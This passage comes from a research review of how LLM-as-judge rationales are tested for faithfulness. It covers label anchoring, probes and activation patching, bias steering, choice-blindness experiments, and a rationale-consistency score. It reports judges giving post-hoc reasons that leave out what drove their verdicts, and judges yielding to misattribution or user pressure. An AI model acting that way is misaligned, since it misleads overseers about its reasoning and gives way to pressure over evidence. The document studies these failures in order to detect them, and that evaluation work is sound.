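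Depending on the judge, 76% to 85% of direct verdicts changed after the true labels were revealed. The range was 76% to 82% with criteria and 5% to 22% with locked evidence. Tapwal and colleagues conclude that locking the evidence protects judges against misleading labels.

However, their other results make it doubtful that the direct judges were following the labels. This table gives the number of direct verdicts, out of 1,000, that favoured summary 1:

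| Judge | Blind | True labels | Flipped labels | Verdicts changed after the reveal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 85% |
| Llama | 470 | 860 | 760 | 78% |
| Mistral | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 76% |
| Qwen | 460 | 750 | 750 | 83% |
| Zephyr | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 82% |

All five judges favoured summary 1 even when the labels were swapped, whereas a judge that favoured one kind of author should have switched towards summary 2. The paper calls these results negligible anchoring in one place and strong anchoring in another. Mistral picked summary 1 every time with either set of labels, yet changed 76% of its verdicts after the true labels were revealed. If these figures come from the same pairs, the true labels cannot explain the changes, since Mistral also picked summary 1 when it saw those labels from the start. It may have changed its verdicts because a correction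 seemed to call for a different answer. Asking the judge again with the same labels would test this.

The number of ties gives stronger support for locked evidence. Without labels, judges using criteria declared ties in 71% to 84% of comparisons, and judges using locked evidence did so in 82% to 94%. When true labels appeared, ties fell to between 8% and 22% with criteria but hardly changed with locked evidence. The summaries were nearly identical, so a good judge should keep declaring ties when labels appear. But a judge that called almost everything a tie would get the same result, so the protocol also needs testing on pairs with a clear winner.

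### Problems with the measurements

Tapwal and colleagues summarise the effect of labels with an anchoring score. Let T be the increase in the share of verdicts for the summary the label favours, O the increase for the other summary, and E the increase in ties, with any decrease counted as zero. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

anchoring score = T / (T + O + E)

The score is the share of the movement that went towards the favoured summary, so it does not show how much movement there was. With true labels, Qwen's direct verdicts moved 29 percentage points towards the favoured summary, for a score of 1.00. With locked evidence, they moved 1.0 point towards it and 0.3 points towards the other, for a score of 0.77. The scores look fairly close, though the first shift towards the favoured summary was 29 times as large. When a judge never declares a tie, as with the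 direct verdicts here, one summary's gain is always the other's loss, so the score has to be about 1 or 0. One changed verdict in 1,000 is enough for a score of 1.

The same problem exaggerates the results for style. When the researchers padded one summary or made its tone more confident, the criteria protocol did worst, with anchoring scores of 0.90 to 0.97. The actual shifts towards the padded summary were 9 to 14 points with criteria, 4 to 11 with direct verdicts and 0 to 2 with locked evidence. The shifts towards the more confident summary were 8 to 14, 4 to 11 and 0 to 2 respectively. Locked evidence still has a clear advantage, but the other two protocols differ by only a few points, and the paper gives no confidence intervals or results from repeated runs.

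It is also unclear whether the criteria protocol made the judges reason first. According to the paper, they wrote notes and scores before the verdict, but in the printed prompt the verdict comes before the explanation. If the judges followed the printed prompt, they wrote their explanations after deciding, and the poor results are not evidence against reasoning before a decision.

The figures for changes in the explanations look wrong. Adding labels reportedly changed the explanation by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. The researchers calculated this change as (1 − cosine similarity) / 2, where cosine similarity compares the embeddings of two texts and runs from −1 to 1. The reported values therefore imply similarities of −0.50 to −0.62, which would mean the embeddings point in largely opposite directions. That is unlikely for two short English texts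 by the same judge about the same summaries. The same measure gave only 0.08 to 0.28 in the tests of padding and confidence. The researchers may have forgotten to divide by two in the label test, which would make the similarities 0.19 to 0.25.

Tapwal and colleagues call stability under irrelevant labels necessary but not sufficient for reliable explanations. A judge could ignore every label and still write notes that had no effect on its scores.

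### Whether a judge follows its own evidence

Xu's fact-checking experiment shows why writing evidence first may not be enough. Four judges listed the evidence for and against each claim, then received their own list along with the original evidence and gave a verdict. On claims with mixed evidence, three of the four judges wrongly picked a side less often when they had the list:

| Judge | Without the list | With the list | Change in points (95% interval) |
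| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 18.0% | −11.3 (−18.7 to −4.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.2% | 22.1% | −8.1 (−14.8 to −1.3) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.3% | 38.9% | −9.4 (−18.1 to −0.7) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.6% | 25.0% | +3.4 (−4.1 to +10.8) |

GPT-5.6 Terra improved partly because it called more claims conflicting in general. It wrongly did so for 20% of claims with one-sided evidence, up from 9%. In 18 of the 27 cases where it still picked a side on mixed evidence, it had listed evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 had done the same in 23 of its 33 cases.

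For a preference judge with locked notes, the deletion and corruption tests would show whether the notes affect the scores. An evaluator could take a note that credits B with a correct figure for moonlight, rewrite it to say the figure is wrong, and have the judge score both answers again. B's accuracy score should fall, while its fluency score should barely change. If the accuracy score does not fall, the evaluator can repeat the test with the answers removed from the scoring prompt. A drop that appears only then would mean the judge had been scoring from the answers and ignoring its notes.

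## Looking for the verdict's basis inside the model

Editing a judge's notes can show that the notes did not produce the verdict, but not what did. If a judge scores B highly no matter how researchers edit its notes about moonlight, the reason for the score must lie in how the model processed the two answers. When a judge's weights are public, researchers can look for that reason inside the model.

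### Probes and patching

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Mistral-Small-24B, one of the judges discussed below, has 40 layers, each producing 5,120 activations per token.

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. To build one, an evaluator runs the judge on many labelled pairs and saves the activations at the point where the verdict comes. The evaluator then fits a weight to each number so that the weighted sum predicts some property of the pair, such as which response people preferred. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the probe's estimate that people preferred B is:

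P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A probe's high accuracy on new pairs shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the judge uses it. For example, a probe could probably tell which answer is longer even if the judge's verdict doesn't depend on length, because a model that has processed both answers is likely to encode their lengths.

In activation patching, the evaluator runs the judge on two inputs, copies the activations at one layer and token from the first run into the same place in the second, and lets the remaining layers finish. The evaluator changes nothing else in the second run, so if its verdict changes, the copied activations caused the change. Patching can therefore support a causal claim, which a probe alone cannot. Ablation, which removes part of the activations, and steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to them, can also support causal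 claims.

### What probes recovered from judges

For *Opening LLM Judges*, researchers at Microsoft trained probes on 50 open-weight judges to predict human preferences on eight benchmarks. These are the average accuracies on five of them:

| Benchmark | Judge's verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Probe | Response length alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 | 0.96 |
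| LLMBar (adversarial part) | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 | 0.80 |
| MT-Bench | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 | 0.62 |
| JudgeBench | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 | 0.52 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.49 |

The probe used activations from both orders of the answers, so it is fairer to compare it with the averaged verdict. In that comparison, the probe scored 0.22 higher than the judges on RewardBench 2 and slightly lower on HH-RLHF.

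The last column is a classifier that uses only response length. The probes gained most on the benchmarks where length alone is nearly enough to identify the better response, and on RewardBench 2 the length classifier beat the probe. LLMBar contains pairs written so that the worse answer looks better on the surface, so a probe can do well there by learning that the shorter answer is usually the better one.

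The researchers checked for this by removing the influence of length and eight other surface features before training the probe. Its accuracy on LLMBar fell from 0.846 to 0.686, still above the 0.507 scored by a probe trained on shuffled labels. The activations therefore contain some information about human preferences beyond the measured surface features, though much less than one would infer from the original 0.846.

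The probe learned from human labels how to weight the activations, and the judges may never combine them that way, so its results don't show that the judges had identified the right answer and then gave the wrong one. A probe trained on LLMBar also failed on RewardBench 2, so it had probably learned, at least in part, what separates good answers from bad ones on LLMBar.

### Where patching changed the verdict

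The same researchers used activation patching on 41 of the judges. They ran each pair in both orders and copied the activations at the point of decision from one run into the other, trying ten depths in the network. For each judge, they recorded the shallowest depth at which this changed the verdict on most of the 8 to 12 pairs tested. The median was 58% of the way through the network, or roughly layer 23 of 40. This figure is approximate because they tried only ten depths and tested few pairs per judge.

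They also tried to read the verdict from each layer by applying the model's final output step early. This first worked at a median depth of 91%. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching changed the verdict at an earlier layer than the first one where it was readable. An evaluator who only looked for a readable verdict would place the decision too late.

These patches show where the activations can determine the choice, but not on what basis. In the sunlight example, swapping the answers changes the positions of the long answer, the confident one and the one with the error. The patch copies all these changes at once, so a changed verdict fits every explanation of why the judge picked B. A more informative patch would come from a run in which only B's moonlight error had been corrected.

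*Opening LLM Judges* separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

| Claim | Evidence for it | In the sunlight example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The information is present | A probe predicts it on new pairs | The activations indicate which answer contains an error |
| A component affects the verdict | Patching or removing the component changes the verdict | Copying the activations at layer 23 makes the judge pick A |
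| The judge used the information | Changing only that information inside the model changes the verdict | The judge picked B because B seemed to contain fewer errors |

The researchers claim to have established the first two and leave the third open. The explanation "Because it is more accurate" is faithful only if the third is true. The first two do not establish the third, because the layer where patching works may hold information about accuracy, length and position, and the verdict may depend on only one of them. Across judges, how early patching could change the verdict was also almost uncorrelated with how much the probes gained (the correlation was 0.06).

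The study's evidence on biases comes closer to supporting the third claim. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Switching off the few heads most involved in position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. For length bias, the researchers found a direction in the activations, which is a fixed pattern of numbers whose strength varies with length. Removing it changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers.

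However, removing the length direction did not bring the verdicts closer to human preferences, as it should have if the model's judgement had been sound apart from length bias.

### Adding and subtracting a bias

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied bias directions in more detail. Its judges scored single answers from 1 to 10, so they made no preference judgements. The researchers altered the presentation of each answer in seven ways without changing its content. For example, they added a note that "19% of previous reviewers rated this response as high-quality". Unfavourable notes of this kind lowered the average score given by Llama-3.1-8B from 5.84 to 4.28. Human raters compared answers with and without the notes and considered them equally good.

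To find a direction for a bias, they took pairs in which the alteration had lowered the score by at least two points. They subtracted the activations for the original answer from those for the altered one and summarised the differences as a single direction v. They then steered the judge at one layer:

h' = h + α × v

Here α sets the strength of the edit. The judge gave an unaltered answer a low score like those of altered answers when α was positive, and gave an altered answer close to its original score when α was negative.

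The paper reports that the right direction had at least ten times the effect of a random direction of the same size, but its other comparisons suggest a somewhat smaller difference. The right direction had 2 to 2.5 times the effect of the direction for a different bias, which had 2.8 to 4.5 times the effect of a random one. Multiplying these ratios gives a difference of about 6 to 11 times between the right direction and a random one.

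Subtracting the direction for one bias had 40% to 50% of its usual effect when a different bias was affecting the judge. Part of each direction may therefore represent something general, such as a negative assessment of the answer. This is plausible because Xu and colleagues fitted the directions to cases where the score had dropped. They conclude only that the directions are sufficient to control the score, and do not claim that the biases normally act through them.

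The directions can also help predict whether an altered answer will lose at least one point. A simple classifier using them did this with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not seen, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text.

### Comparing the activations with the rationale

Neither study tests a rationale. *Opening LLM Judges* is about verdicts, and the default prompt in *Inside the Unfair Judge* calls for only a number. But two of the four prompts that Xu and colleagues tried call for reasoning before the score, and unfavourable alterations still lowered scores with these prompts. Researchers could therefore run the comparison with existing materials.

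Suppose a preference judge picks the longer answer in 100 pairs and gives a reason each time. An evaluator subtracts the length direction and runs the judge again, then does the same with a random direction:

| Edit to the activations | Verdicts that change | Original rationales for those verdicts that mention length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subtract the length direction | 30 | 3 |
| Subtract a random direction of the same size | 6 | 0 |

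In 27 of the 30 cases, the original rationale left out length. Even if as many as six of those verdicts would have changed after any edit of that size, about 21 rationales still omitted something the verdict depended on.

Subtracting a direction leaves both answers unchanged, unlike shortening B, but it is hard to know what the direction represents. If the judge treats long answers as thorough, the "length" direction may also represent thoroughness, and a rationale that praised B's thoroughness would be closer to the truth than it appears from the table.

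The evaluator can also look at the new rationales. If the judge switches to A and stops calling B more accurate, length had probably affected its assessment of accuracy as well as its choice. If it switches to A but still writes that B is more accurate, length affected the choice in some way other than through the assessment of accuracy.

### A stricter control

Experiments in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) suggest that a random direction may be too lenient a control. Eftekharizadeh asked whether a model that explains an answer after giving it draws on what caused the answer or invents a reason to fit. The models answered multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In the three main models, which had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points.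 In their explanations, the models attributed the answer to the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

The missing acknowledgements have two possible causes. The computation behind the explanation may not use the cue at all, or it may use the cue without naming it. Eftekharizadeh looked inside the models for evidence of use, and paired each kind of evidence with a control that lacked the specific information in question:

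| Evidence that the explanation uses the cue | Control | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few components account for much of the cue's effect on the explanation | Random components of the same kind from the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the effect of the random ones, below the 2.0 required in advance |
| Patching activations from the answering run into the explaining run changes the explanation's predicted next word | Activations from a run in which the expert named a different option | Both changed it by almost the same amount (0.194 and 0.189) |
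| Editing the direction that encodes the cue changes the predicted next word | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels | In the model with the largest effect, the scrambled direction produced 61% to 76% of it |

The second result is a reason for caution about patching in general. The patch had nearly the same effect whichever option the expert had named, so it may have disturbed the model without passing on any information about the cue.

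In the third row, the direction predicted the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.955) and clearly beat a random direction that matched the usual spread of the activations. Only the scrambled-label control showed that most of the effect did not depend on the cue's identity. Even the full effect was only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue in the prompt. Xu and colleagues used a random direction and another bias's direction as controls, but not scrambled labels. It would be useful to also refit their directions after shuffling which answers count as altered.

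A fourth, smaller model did pass one version of the third test. However, the edit along the cue direction was about three times as large as the edit along the scrambled direction and about twelve times as large as the edit along the random one. Edits along directions of the same length can differ in size because an edit also depends on how much the activations already point that way. Eftekharizadeh reports this problem along with the pass. He describes the failures as "not established" and does not claim that the explanations ignore the cue, since the cue could act through a part of the model he did not test.

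### Two confounds in testing an explanation

Eftekharizadeh describes two problems with his design that would also affect tests on judges.

First, he wrote the answer into the prompt. Every model had to explain the option the expert had named, even on questions where it would have answered differently. Explaining an imposed answer is a different task from explaining a chosen one, because the model never had a reason for the imposed answer and can only construct one. The analysis pools both kinds, but only the cases where the model had followed the expert clearly test how it explains its own choices. The models also wrote differently in the two cases. The largest of the three main models mentioned the expert in 3.1% of explanations when it had followed the cue and 16.7% when it had not.

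The second problem is that switching the cue changes two things. Suppose the model has to explain answer (B), and the expert's recommendation is switched from (B) to (C). This changes both which option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer. A change inside the model could be a response to the disagreement rather than to the option named.

With three or more options, an evaluator can avoid this by switching the expert's recommendation from (A) to (C) while the model explains (B), so that the expert disagrees with the model both times. A preference judgement has only two responses, so switching the recommendation always changes whether the expert agrees with the judge. The evaluator could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of agreement by having the judge explain both verdicts under both recommendations and averaging over the verdicts. But one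 of the two verdicts under each recommendation would be imposed on the judge, so the first problem would apply to half of the explanations.

### Asking another model to read the activations

A probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, and examples labelled with a judge's reasons are hard to get. An activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations, seems to avoid this problem because an evaluator could ask it why the judge picked B.

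Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found that the answer can depend heavily on how the question is worded. The experiment tested one 8-billion-parameter model on one problem, in which a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 responses.

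To check the oracle, Jo gave it activations from the point where the model was already writing its recommendation to walk, which should have been easy to read correctly. Jo asked about the same activations in three ways. The oracle was right in 2 of 16 cases when asked "What answer is this model going to give?", in 7 when asked what the model was recommending, and in 11 when asked whether the model was going to say walk or drive. An evaluator who had used only the first question might have concluded that the activations contained no sign of the answer.

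A closed question causes a different problem because the oracle has to pick one of the given answers. On activations from unrelated prompts, such as ones about philosophy or recipes, it answered "drive" in 19 of 23 cases. "Walk" was therefore the more informative answer, and the oracle gave it in 15 of 22 cases on activations from just before the model stated its recommendation. Jo treats this as preliminary evidence that the model had already selected walking before stating it.

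But the model went on to recommend driving in six of those 22 cases, and the oracle had answered "walk" in five of those six. Jo suggests that the model leaned towards walking at first and later corrected itself. The oracle may also have been responding to the problem, since a 100-metre trip suggests walking whatever the model has decided. Jo showed that the oracle was not simply repeating words from the activations it received, but the unrelated prompts cannot rule out an effect of the problem.

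Asking an oracle "Did the judge pick B for accuracy or for length?" would carry the same risks. The evaluator would first need to test that exact wording on judges whose reasons are known, such as one trained to pick the longer answer and one trained to pick the answer with fewer errors. Both judges should see the same pairs of answers, so that an oracle that responds only to the texts would give the same answer for both judges.

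## Telling the judge it chose the other response

An evaluator without access to a model's weights can still test the model's explanations by misreporting its verdict to it. Suppose a judge compares the two answers about sunlight and picks B. The evaluator then tells the judge that it picked A and asks what made A better. The judge's output may correct this. If it explains A's merits instead, the explanation cannot be a report of why the judge chose A, because the judge chose B.

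In this test, the evaluator deliberately tells the judge that it chose the response it rejected, then asks it to explain why. Psychologists developed the test for people, and they call a failure to notice the swap *choice blindness*. Eftekharizadeh's models also had to explain answers they might not have chosen, but that mismatch was unintended and made his results harder to interpret.

### Stockings and photographs

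*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly whether it could have had an effect, nearly everyone denied it.

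In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and were later asked to name things such as a detergent. Across eight such tasks, the word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected word (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the word pairs when they explained their answers. They said things like "I like the Tide box", which may well have been true.

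Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly cause it, such as the weave of the stockings, rather than by remembering how they made it. As evidence, they cited several experiments in which people who had only read a description of the situation predicted the same influences that the participants reported. On this account, a stated reason can still be correct, because the plausible cause is sometimes the real one.

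They acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. They also accepted that participants in their studies may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor being varied. That defence is weaker for the stockings, because the pairs did not differ in weave or anything else except position.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to sceptics, argues that they have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Even if this is right, a rationale can be unfaithful, because a shopper could accurately report comparing the weave but leave out that the item's position settled the choice.

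Unlike the stockings study, *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) had people explain choices they had not made. The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it.

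Participants noticed the swap at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if we include everyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed. Participants noticed no more often when the faces looked quite different from each other.

Raters who did not know which photographs the experimenter had swapped found the reasons people gave for the swapped ones just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some reasons could only have been about the face the person had not chosen, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman cited the dark hair of the woman in the swapped photograph. Others could only have been about the face they had chosen, such as a smile that the woman in the swapped photograph did not have. So the same question produced some reasons that were invented and others that seem to be remembered.

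Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this result, in which the reasons people give for their real choices are also suspect. But a true report and an invented one can sound equally confident, so their similarity does not show that they were produced in the same way. *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) later presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

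### People who compared AI responses

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, ran the test on preference judgements. Fifty people, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. After half of their choices, Wu showed them one response on a new page, told them they had selected it as the better one, and asked why. Four times per person, it was the response they had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other response.

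Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, so 91% of the swaps went undetected. The written justifications fell into four groups:

| What the justification was about | Trials | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The swap itself | 18 (9%) | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The response the participant had chosen | 69 (34.5%) | Praise for details about Columbus that were in the chosen response |
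| The response shown in its place | 42 (21%) | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only the swapped response had one |
| Nothing specific to either response | 71 (35.5%) | "Good response. I like it" |

In one trial, the question was why Lucifer is known as the morning star. The participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

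Only the 42 justifications in the third group are clear cases of people giving reasons for a choice they had not made. They make up about a fifth of the trials, far below the 91% that went undetected. The 69 in the second group may be true reports of the original choice. Some participants may have written from memory without reading the page closely, or noticed a mistake without mentioning it. Eleven people made all 18 objections, and another nine never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

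The participants may also have had little at stake in their choices. They agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, against about 50% for guessing, so careful professional annotators might notice more swaps. Wu gives a 95% interval of 86.2% to 94.2% for the share of swaps that went undetected, but this treats the 200 trials as independent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because a few people made all the objections. Language models sorted the justifications into groups. A manual check changed few of their decisions, and a second round of model raters then moved 13 more justifications.

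Wu also trained two small reward models on data with some labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of winning and losing responses halved when about 16% of the labels were reversed for one model and 33% for the other. In the smaller model, accuracy at picking the winner fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who checked only accuracy could miss the damage. The participants had already recorded their choices when the swap took place, so the 91% is not an estimate of how many real labels are wrong.

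### Fifteen judges under misattribution and pressure

For the models, Wu used 200 pairs from the same dataset and fifteen judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each judge chose a response and explained its choice. Its reply stayed in the conversation, and the next message took one of three forms:

- *Control*: the message correctly stated which response the judge had preferred and asked it to elaborate.
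- *Calm misattribution*: the message used the same wording but named the other response.
- *Pressure*: the message correctly stated the judge's choice, then claimed that the other response was much better and suggested reconsidering.

Nine judges accepted the calm misattribution at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. Under pressure, the median acceptance rate across thirteen judges was 91.4%. This excludes the other two judges because a coding error mixed misattribution into their pressure messages.

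The high rate under pressure shows that the judges' verdicts were easy to overturn. It does not show that the judges were mistaken about what they had chosen, since the message stated their choice correctly. A judge that gives way may then write a rationale that mentions only the merits of its new choice and omits the user's opinion, which changed the verdict. The rationales in the label-swap experiments omitted the labels in much the same way.

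In a pilot study, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 99 of 100 false claims about which response it had preferred. In the one case it accepted, it had originally picked response B for trying to steer the discussion back to practical steps, and had called A unhelpful and repetitive. After being told that it had preferred A, it wrote that A directly addressed the request and that B introduced a confusing tangent. A reader who saw only the second explanation would have no reason to doubt it.

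Wu also tested the judges with a first reply that contained only the label of the chosen response and no reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the calm misattribution rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen judges and fell in one, while six detected nearly every misattribution with or without the reasoning. Wu concludes that some judges detect the swap by comparing the message with their earlier text, and that others reread the responses.

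The first half of this explanation does not fit the experiment very well. The label was still in the conversation, so DeepSeek-R1 had a record of its choice and could check the user's claim by simply comparing "A" with "B". It may have gone along with the user because it no longer had an earlier argument to contradict, or it may have read the message as a request to make the case for A. An evaluator could tell these possibilities apart by first asking the judge which response it had chosen, and only then asking for reasons.

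Wu reports that judges accepted misattributions more often when their original preference was weak. But Wu counts a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human label, and does not measure how strongly the judge favoured its choice. In those cases, the false attribution named the response that people had preferred, which was probably easier to defend. Counting the judge's verdicts over repeated runs would measure strength better.

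All fifteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may have quite different acceptance rates.

### An answer shown as the model's own

A judge may also reject a false attribution because it tends to defend whatever answer the conversation shows as its own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found this tendency, known as choice-supportive bias, in models that answered factual questions. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, picked one of two latitudes for a city. It then received advice from a fictional second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers let Gemma see its first answer in some runs and replaced that answer with "xx" in others.

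| Source given for the first answer | Final answer differed, first answer visible | Final answer differed, first answer hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 13.1% | 32.5% |
| Another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

These figures are averages over runs with agreeing advice, opposing advice and no advice. Gemma never changed its answer when it could see that answer and received no advice. The bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to another model, so the bias depended on which model appeared to have given the answer. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the bias too.

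The model evidently looked at the question again instead of just copying its earlier answer. In an easier task, it had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed 74.5% of these planted answers, compared with 8.8% of its real ones. But it still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, in a task chosen because the model could do it almost perfectly.

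This planted answer is closer to the photograph experiment than Wu's misattribution is, because people who received the wrong photograph could see nothing that contradicted it, whereas Wu's judges could see their real verdict. Choice-supportive bias would have made those judges more likely to reject the false attribution. If the evaluator also edited the judge's earlier reply to name A, the same bias would make the judge more likely to accept A.

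Kumaran and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to opposing advice. Suppose a model is 75% confident in answer B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should become:

P(B is correct) = (0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) = 0.56

Confidence should therefore fall by 0.19, and the model should keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its first answer, its confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as this rule requires after opposing advice, but about 1.1 times as far after agreeing advice. A fall of 2.58 times 0.19 would leave confidence in B at 0.27, and the model would switch to A.

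A similar oversensitivity may explain why so many of Wu's judges gave way under pressure. However, the latitude questions had correct answers and the adviser had a stated accuracy, while Wu's judges were given an unsupported opinion about which of two responses was better.

### Why detection does not establish faithfulness

Accepted misattributions show that a model can write a fluent, specific rationale for a choice it never made. Fluency and detail are therefore no evidence that a rationale draws on the real reasons for a verdict. But whether a judge notices a false attribution says little about whether its original rationale was faithful, as these cases show:

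| Original verdict and rationale | What produced the verdict | Original rationale faithful? | Reply when told it chose the other answer | Detected? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B, "it is more accurate" | B's length | no | "I chose B, because it is more accurate" | yes |
| B, "it is more accurate" | B's length | no | Praises A for being concise | no |
| A, "B is wrong about moonlight" | B's error about moonlight | yes | "I chose A, because B is wrong about moonlight" | yes |
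| A, "B is wrong about moonlight" | B's error about moonlight | yes | Praises B for its detail | no |

In the first row, the judge detects the swap by rereading its earlier reply, and repeats a false reason in the process. In the last row, it gives a true reason for its verdict and then goes along with the user's mistake.

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outside observers suggests a more informative test. An evaluator could collect 200 of a judge's rationales, show the same pairs and verdicts to a different model, and ask it to explain why somebody might have made each choice. The evaluator would then run the edit test on both sets of explanations.

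If 70% of the judge's reasons affected its verdicts and only 45% of the other model's did, the judge's rationales would contain information that an outsider could not infer from the answers and the verdict. The judge could still have produced them from knowledge of its general tendencies, such as favouring lists, without any access to how it reached a particular verdict. If both rates were about 45%, the judge's rationales would be no more accurate than an outsider's guesses, although many of those guesses would be right.

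## Comparing the judge's reasons with human reasons

Some datasets record why people preferred one response, so an evaluator can check whether a judge gives the same reasons. The check needs no edits to the responses and no access to the judge's weights. Unlike an accuracy score, it can also identify a judge that picks the right response but explains the choice badly. However, an explanation can match people's reasons and still not be faithful, because the judge may have based its choice on something else.

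### Why a two-way choice hides bad reasoning

Suppose a judge has a valid reason for its verdict in 40 of 100 pairs and gets all 40 right. It guesses on the other 60 and gets 30 of them right by luck. Its accuracy is 70%, but 30 of its 70 correct verdicts, or 43%, have no valid reason behind them. If v is the share of pairs for which the judge has a valid reason, then:

accuracy = v + (1 − v) / 2

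share of correct verdicts with no valid reason = (1 − accuracy) / accuracy

If the same judge had to solve 100 mathematics problems with numerical answers, nearly all of its 60 guesses would be wrong. It would score about 40%, and almost every correct answer would have valid reasoning behind it.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses this contrast to argue against training judges on verdicts alone, because a lucky guess also earns the reward for a correct label. Developers who train models on mathematics often avoid this problem by dropping multiple-choice questions or turning them into open ones. They can't do the same with preference judgements, which always have two candidates.

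The paper tests the argument on mathematics problems and on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which expert annotators explained their preferences. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's reasoning with a reference solution or with the annotators' comments. Correct answers with bad reasoning were very rare in mathematics. On HelpSteer3, the reasons failed this comparison in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model.

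These failures need not be guesses. A judge that always picks the longer response might be right 70% of the time without a valid reason for any of its correct verdicts. Another judge might reason carefully about every pair, disagree with the annotators on 30% of them, and have valid reasons for all of its correct verdicts. We can therefore infer very little about a judge's reasons from its accuracy alone, and the 43% applies only to a judge that guesses when it has no reason.

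### Counting the human reasons a judge finds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, propose a score called rationale consistency, which is roughly the share of the human reasons that also appear in the judge's rationale. The researchers, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, call their procedure MetaJudge. It works as follows:

1. GPT-5 splits the annotators' comments on a pair into separate points, each about a specific problem in one of the responses. It drops praise, vague remarks, repetitions and contradictions.
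2. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Every judge has to list the same number of reasons, for example five.
3. Another model scores how fully each human point appears in the judge's list, from 0 to 1. A vague reason such as "B is more logical" scores 0.
4. The procedure pairs human points with the judge's reasons one to one, in whatever way gives the highest total. One broad reason therefore cannot earn credit for several human points.

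For each pair of responses, the result is the total match score divided by the number of human points. Rationale consistency is the average over all pairs:

rationale consistency = average of (total match score / number of human points)

The test set has 1,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, each with three to seven human points.

In one of these pairs, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with the message that playing in advance relieves stress and a "count limit 100". The annotators preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. Their reasons were very different:

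| Human point | In o3-mini's reasons | In o3's reasons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leaves out the name "Tips" | no | yes |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit advertisements | no | no |
| A exceeds 100 characters | no | yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | no | yes |
| Score | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

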